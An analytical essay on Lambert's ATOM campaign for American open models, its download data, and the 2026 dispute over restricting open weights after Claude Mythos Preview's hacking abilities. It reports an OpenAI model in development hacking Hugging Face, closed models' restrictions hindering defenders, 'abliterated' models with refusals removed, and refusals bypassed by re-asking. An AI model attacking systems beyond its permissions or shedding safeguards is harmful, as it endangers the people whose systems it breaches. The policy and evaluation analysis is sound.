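The campaign also led to a large data project. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026, mainly through downloads from Hugging Face. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for six large developers up to July 2025, and since then their own software has recorded the totals daily. They assign each model to a region by its developer's headquarters.

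| Region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

China passed the US in model downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads, more than four fifths of the Chinese total and nearly twice Llama's 476 million. The regional figures add up to 2.04 billion, although Lambert and Brand also give a total of over 3 billion for the models they track.

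Small models collect far more downloads than large ones, so the two also devised a Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM = a model's downloads ÷ the 10th-highest count among models of similar size at the same age

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release. The 10th-highest count among models its size was 500,000, so its score, the ratio of the two, was 4.8. Some American models do very well on this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1.

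None of these figures measures how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a model 1,000 times adds 1,000 downloads, while a bank that downloads it once and runs it for its entire staff adds one. Repeated requests inflate the counts of small models most, and Qwen owes much of its lead to small models. The regional figures also reflect the location of developers rather than users.

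Lambert and Brand filtered unusual spikes out of the data up to July 2025, when China overtook the US, but not out of later data, so part of the later growth may be noise. Other measures show the same trend, so its direction is more certain than its size. Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, Chinese models' share of open-model text rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, though OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most-used open models each month.

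### Effect on policy

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, 12 days before ATOM. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes that the plan has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. ATOM can't have caused that section to be included, but Lambert may have contributed in other ways. He says in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that he co-wrote Ai2's submission to the public consultation and had some private discussions with White House staff.

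How much difference this made is unknown. In ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, an ally recalls that he and Lambert "have been banging on of late" about Chinese open models, and welcomes the section without claiming credit for it. Others had already raised the issue in Washington, including Tim Fist, who warned in testimony to Congress that China was distributing near-frontier models worldwide for free.

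The campaign's launch on 4 August probably did not lead to the funding that soon followed. On 14 August, Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia to build fully open models for science. The total falls within Lambert's July estimate. But funders don't arrange an award of that size in ten days, and it went to a project led by another Ai2 researcher, Noah Smith. OpenAI must also have been preparing gpt-oss well before the campaign launched.

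Signatures and attention are the effects clearly attributable to ATOM. It's FOSS and The New Stack covered the campaign, and Price (2025) shared The New Stack's report with librarians in *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*. A post on the OSI's forum, *Ai2 and fully Open AI models*, mentioned the campaign alongside Ai2's award. In July 2026, many technology companies signed an open letter, published by Microsoft, that makes a similar case for American leadership in open-weight AI, but the similarity doesn't show that they got the argument from Lambert.

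### What purists object to

Free-software advocates have aimed much of their criticism at the OSI's definition, and some of it predates ATOM, so it applies to Lambert only by extension.

Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that allows secret data "makes no sense". In a debate among Debian Linux developers, Stoutner (2025) would accept models without available training data only in the distribution's non-free section.

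Lambert mostly agrees with them about the words. In the ATOM essay, he uses "open source models" for releases that include everything, from training data to a permissive licence. That is stricter than the OSI's definition, and it excludes both DeepSeek R1 and any model with a revenue limit. But he also thinks that openness comes in degrees. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends a paper by Irene Solaiman that places releases on a gradient. A gradient shows that R1 gives users more than Devstral 2 does, but it is less helpful to a Debian maintainer or a company lawyer, who has to accept or reject a model.

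Another complaint is that loose usage erodes the term's meaning. Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, says the OSI's meaning of "open source" now differs significantly from what most software-freedom advocates understand by the term. ATOM could be criticized on similar grounds because its name refers to truly open models, but its rankings and download counts cover open-weight models of every kind. An American company can therefore narrow the measured gap with China without publishing any data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that "open-weight" is the most precise term for what they count, but they use "open" interchangeably with it.

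Building on a restricted model can also make a release less open. Under the GNU Project's rules, a free licence may not require users to comply with a nonfree program's licence. Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, so Meta's terms still applied however much data and code Ai2 published. Lambert says the best American models are "plagued by the Llama license". Ai2 avoids this problem with Olmo by training its own base models.

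Outputs from other models are a harder case. Ai2 can publish the answers that Qwen and DeepSeek models generated for Olmo 3's SFT data, and others can repeat the training, but they can't rebuild the models that generated those answers. If the answers come from a closed model, its owner's terms may also forbid using them. The ATOM website praises the developer Moondream for making clear that it allows synthetic data use, though permission alone doesn't make a model trained on that data fully reproducible.

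Lambert disagrees with purists about how much should be open. The GNU Project wants users of all software to have the four freedoms. Lambert's goal in July 2025 was for fully open models to match that year's capabilities by 2027, which did not require the best models of 2027 to be open. He now expects open models to trail closed ones permanently and to be useful as complements that businesses can customise. This is more realistic than the ATOM essay's call for open models that are "the best models in the world", but it weakens his argument about research. He had also warned that July that academics might end up studying models that don't reflect the frontier, and a permanent lag makes that likely.

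A national campaign is also in some tension with software meant for everyone. One reader raised this in a comment on Lambert's post about the White House plan, urging scientists to stick together across borders and citing the nuclear test ban as a model. Lambert writes that AI "should be available for all to benefit from", and the licences he favours would allow that. Under Apache 2.0, a laboratory in Beijing can use Olmo 3 on the same terms as one in Seattle. But if the reason to fund open models is competition with China, a funder may well ask why Chinese companies should get them for free. Lambert answers that whoever builds a widely used open model gains influence over the people who build on it.

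## The dispute with safety-focused writers over restricting open weights

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to only a few partners because the model was so good at attacking software. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Some commentators then called for limits on open-weight models, since any attacker could download an open model of that strength. Lambert replied the same week in Interconnects with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He followed it in June with an op-ed written with the newsletter writer Kevin Xu, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, and in July with a third essay, *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026).

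None of the three essays opposes a bill by name. The July one followed reports that the White House was discussing an executive order on open models. It mostly argues against banning such models, whether because of their abilities or because Chinese developers allegedly trained them on American models' outputs. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recounts that on 24 July Microsoft published a letter in favour of open weights, which 235 companies signed. Anthropic didn't sign. Three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, but he warned that people could use models for cyber and biological attacks. At about that time, members of Congress introduced two bills, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in his AI newsletter (*AI #179 Part 2*). The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish safety frameworks and report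 incidents, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut a model down.

### Lambert's case

Across the three essays, Lambert's argument has four premises.

1. **Open models trail closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare.** In April he put the delay at 6 to 18 months and called it a "total blessing".
2. **Downloaded weights are of little use without costly hardware and tools.** He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. It would also need a harness, the software through which a model uses tools and runs programs.
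3. **Openness helps defenders and researchers.** Companies could adapt an open model to find weaknesses in their own code, and outsiders could measure the danger without relying on one private company.
4. **A US ban would not bind other countries.** Attackers could still get the models elsewhere, while the US would lose its influence over how they develop. Only a global agreement could cap open models, and he thinks the world isn't close to one.

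He concludes that a general ban would be a mistake, but he does not rule out narrower restrictions. In April he wanted researchers to study how to monitor, and if necessary regulate, specific abilities of open models.

### How much time the lag gives

Lambert's range soon looked high. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paired open models with closed ones of similar ability and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By August, Lambert was using a range of 3 to 9 months in *Lessons from the hacks*.

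Critics also object that a lag of any length only postpones the danger. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes this argument against Amodei as well as against defenders of open models. Nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed assume that attackers don't have the weights, so they stop working once an open model catches up. According to AISI, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, but permanently loses all of those options once the weights are public.

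Delay still has some value, because flaws that engineers fix in the meantime stay fixed when the open model arrives. But engineers have less time than before, and each stronger model finds more flaws. Lambert accepts much of this. In August he called open release a "one-way door" and said that dangerous abilities would eventually reach open models. He thinks governments should prepare for them, and that a ban would give governments less reason to do so.

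### Who can afford to run one

Lambert asked readers not to treat his cost estimates as ground truth, and they vary a lot. A month earlier, in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he had guessed $100,000 a day for a model a quarter of the size.

An attacker may not need to rent a cluster. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market in which criminals sell access to open models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Part of that market may operate openly. The reading list for Lambert's podcast of 25 October links to two services that offer "abliterated" models, whose makers or users have removed the tendency to refuse requests.

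Paying for models by use is cheap. AISI ran models against a simulated company network, allowing each up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lambert's $10,000 a day would buy more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2, though that model got only about a third of the way through on average, so these attacks didn't match Mythos's quality. Lambert is right that fewer people can run the largest models than can download them, but this is his weakest premise, because that limit protects only against abilities that still require a very large model.

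### Whether openness helps defenders

Lambert's best example came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model still in development hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed models, but their restrictions on cybersecurity work hindered it, so it turned to an open one. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, uses the incident to argue that open models can protect people as well as endanger them. Saxe, though alarmed about GLM-5.2, also complains that defenders couldn't get Mythos. Still, closed developers could solve much of this problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, without anyone publishing weights.

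In the op-ed, Lambert and Xu argue more broadly that transparency mostly makes open models safer, repeating the open-source saying that with enough eyeballs "all bugs are shallow". Mowshowitz replies that this works for software but mostly doesn't for weights. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and correct it for everyone. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and correcting one copy doesn't change the others.

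Access to the weights also makes it easy to remove safeguards. AISI notes that users can often reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again a few times.

Mowshowitz mentions a compromise in which developers let approved researchers examine a model's internals without releasing the model. This would allow some of the safety research Lambert wants, but the developer would still choose who gets access. It also wouldn't help a company that needs to run a model on its own machines, as many defenders do.

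### What a law could do

Mowshowitz's main objection is that a bill can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about that model. The Kill Switch Act, for example, in effect exempts open weights, including dangerous ones, because nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model.

This is a convincing argument against a blanket exemption, but Lambert doesn't ask for one. His interest in regulating specific abilities is compatible with the argument, though he doesn't say which ability should trigger a limit or who would enforce it.

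Amodei agrees with part of Lambert's fourth premise. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says that banning Chinese models in America wouldn't address the risks that worry Anthropic most. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and wants developers to reduce the risks before release. A testing law would have some of the same limits as a ban, because the US government can't make a Chinese developer wait for the results. It would at least cover American releases, which Lambert is trying to encourage.

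Lambert says Chinese developers and their government have reasons of their own to be careful, though the evidence is mixed. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, its next model, for two weeks of safety checks. But when the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

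Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is already too late for containment. He reads a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

### Waiting for a warning

Scott Alexander worries about AI takeover, but his position on open weights is close to Lambert's in practice. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August, he says he is neutral on a ban. He argues that if developers learn to align closed models, a six-month lead would give those models time to warn people about dangerous open ones and help them prepare.

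Misuse troubles him more, but he would wait for the "first foreshock", a limited disaster that would make the government act. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and the median death toll in the non-state attacks he looked up is zero. He admits that because such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. He thinks hacking would probably get people's attention first.

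Lambert also expects the government to act only after real harm, and then to overreact. Alexander is counting on that reaction, which Lambert dreads. Alexander's plan has a weakness specific to open weights, because a ban after the first disaster could stop later releases, but the model that caused it would remain in circulation.

Mowshowitz and Alexander both answer the general case for open weights, and Mowshowitz mainly targets the July letter. Lambert has had more direct exchanges with JS Denain of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their hour-long podcast, Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, opens with recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up its own development, and includes a segment on whether open or closed models are safer.

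Lambert asks whether staff at the leading laboratories have evidence that outsiders lack, or whether their culture has simply become more fearful. Denain doubts the staff have seen anything decisive. He thinks the public evidence is enough to take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion within six months, though he doesn't consider OpenAI's published figures strong evidence for one.

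The dispute over open weights centers on how much weight to give the possibility that AI will become much more capable. Mowshowitz says most supporters of open weights don't believe it will. If it does, waiting for evidence of harm is much riskier. Lambert doesn't quite fit that description, since he told Denain that AI carries "very real risks", but he wants measurements before he accepts restrictions. He took the same position in an earlier exchange with an Interconnects reader, who thought open developers should meet stricter safety standards than closed ones. Lambert agreed for cases with clearer harms, but said "we aren't there yet". The reader replied that good habits are easier to form early.

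### Whose interests

Lambert thinks commercial interest explains much of Anthropic's policy. In July he called its campaign against distillation "regulatory capture", because the company would gain from a US ban on the Chinese developers it accuses of training on Claude's outputs. He said its proposals amounted to banning nearly all Chinese open models, though Amodei denied two weeks later that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights. Mowshowitz says people who allege regulatory capture overlook that the safety rules under discussion would mostly burden the leading companies. His argument defends safety tests better than it defends a crackdown on distillation, which would mostly burden those companies' competitors.

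Lambert distinguishes the company from its employees, whom he doesn't blame, although he remarks that it is easy to believe in a safety culture while on track for "generational wealth". He strongly opposed the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In their March conversation, Ball joked that people who cared only about open source should hope for a broad designation. Lambert answered that such people probably weren't thinking the principles through, and that AI wouldn't be economically sustainable if every model were open.

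Lambert's views also suit his own work. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, says self-interest drives every side of the debate, including academics like himself, for whom open models are a lifeline. Artzi doesn't mention Lambert, but Lambert's research has also depended on open models, and he became a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds them, in the same month as the op-ed.

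In his Harvard lecture in October, Lambert listed his reasons for building open models. He thinks that openness fosters safety and innovation, that the US is losing its hold on AI science, and that sharing the benefits is right. He also listed "a differentiated career path", since he wasn't an AI insider when he started working on language models. He was frank that ambition played a part. In the same lecture, he asked students whether anyone can control an open technology platform, which is a harder question for his side than for Anthropic's.

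### The forecast about an open Mythos

In a May 2026 post on Interconnects, Lambert wrote, "I don't expect an open-weights Mythos this year". He had spoken to most of the Chinese laboratories and thought those with the best open models lacked the computing power. Richer companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance were more cautious about safety.

Another guess in that post, that open models might take 12 months or more to match Opus 4.5 as coding agents, proved wrong within weeks. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, he accepted that GLM-5.2 had reached that level in June, less than seven months after Opus 4.5 came out.

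The forecast about Mythos held through July. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was a much closer match. Anthropic's security researchers tested it on 100 tasks, and Willison quotes their results. Z.ai also published its own scores.

| Open model | Test | Open model's result | Closed models' result |
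|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Runs code of its choice, 41 flaws | 0 | 20 (average of the strongest) |
| Kimi K3 | Simulated network attack, 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 (average of the strongest US models) |
| GLM-5.3 | Takes full control of a program, Anthropic's tasks | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| GLM-5.3 | CyberGym, detecting vulnerabilities | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, building attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |

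Mythos 5 is later than the model Lambert had in mind. GLM-5.3 was slightly behind Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had failed every trial of the same test. Anthropic's team concluded that "a meaningful threshold has clearly been crossed". Lambert agreed, writing in October that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level "by all measures". His forecast was therefore wrong on cybersecurity by his own account, and the lag was less than six months.

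In early October Lambert had made the bolder claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos itself had become public in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. He reconsidered on 30 October in Interconnects' *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after what he called a "barrage of feedback" that included mockery and reasonable discussion.

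Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He still thought the podcaster Rob Wiblin had exaggerated in predicting "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. He found Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, and gave more credit to safety writers who had expected a period of instability.

Lambert's comparison doesn't account for the head start that Anthropic's partners had. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, they had spent months using Mythos to find and fix weaknesses. If Mythos had leaked in April, they would have had no head start. The calm after GLM-5.3 may be a result of the delay, as Lambert's first premise implies, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without one.

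In his July essay, Lambert expected the US to ban or indefinitely delay the strongest open models within six months. By mid-November he was describing a major hack with a popular Chinese open model as "a matter of when, not if". On 2 December, about six weeks before the six months were up, he was still warning that a single attack could lead the government to cut off Chinese models. He hoped American models could replace them, and was encouraged by Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, which he judged to be six months behind the best closed models.
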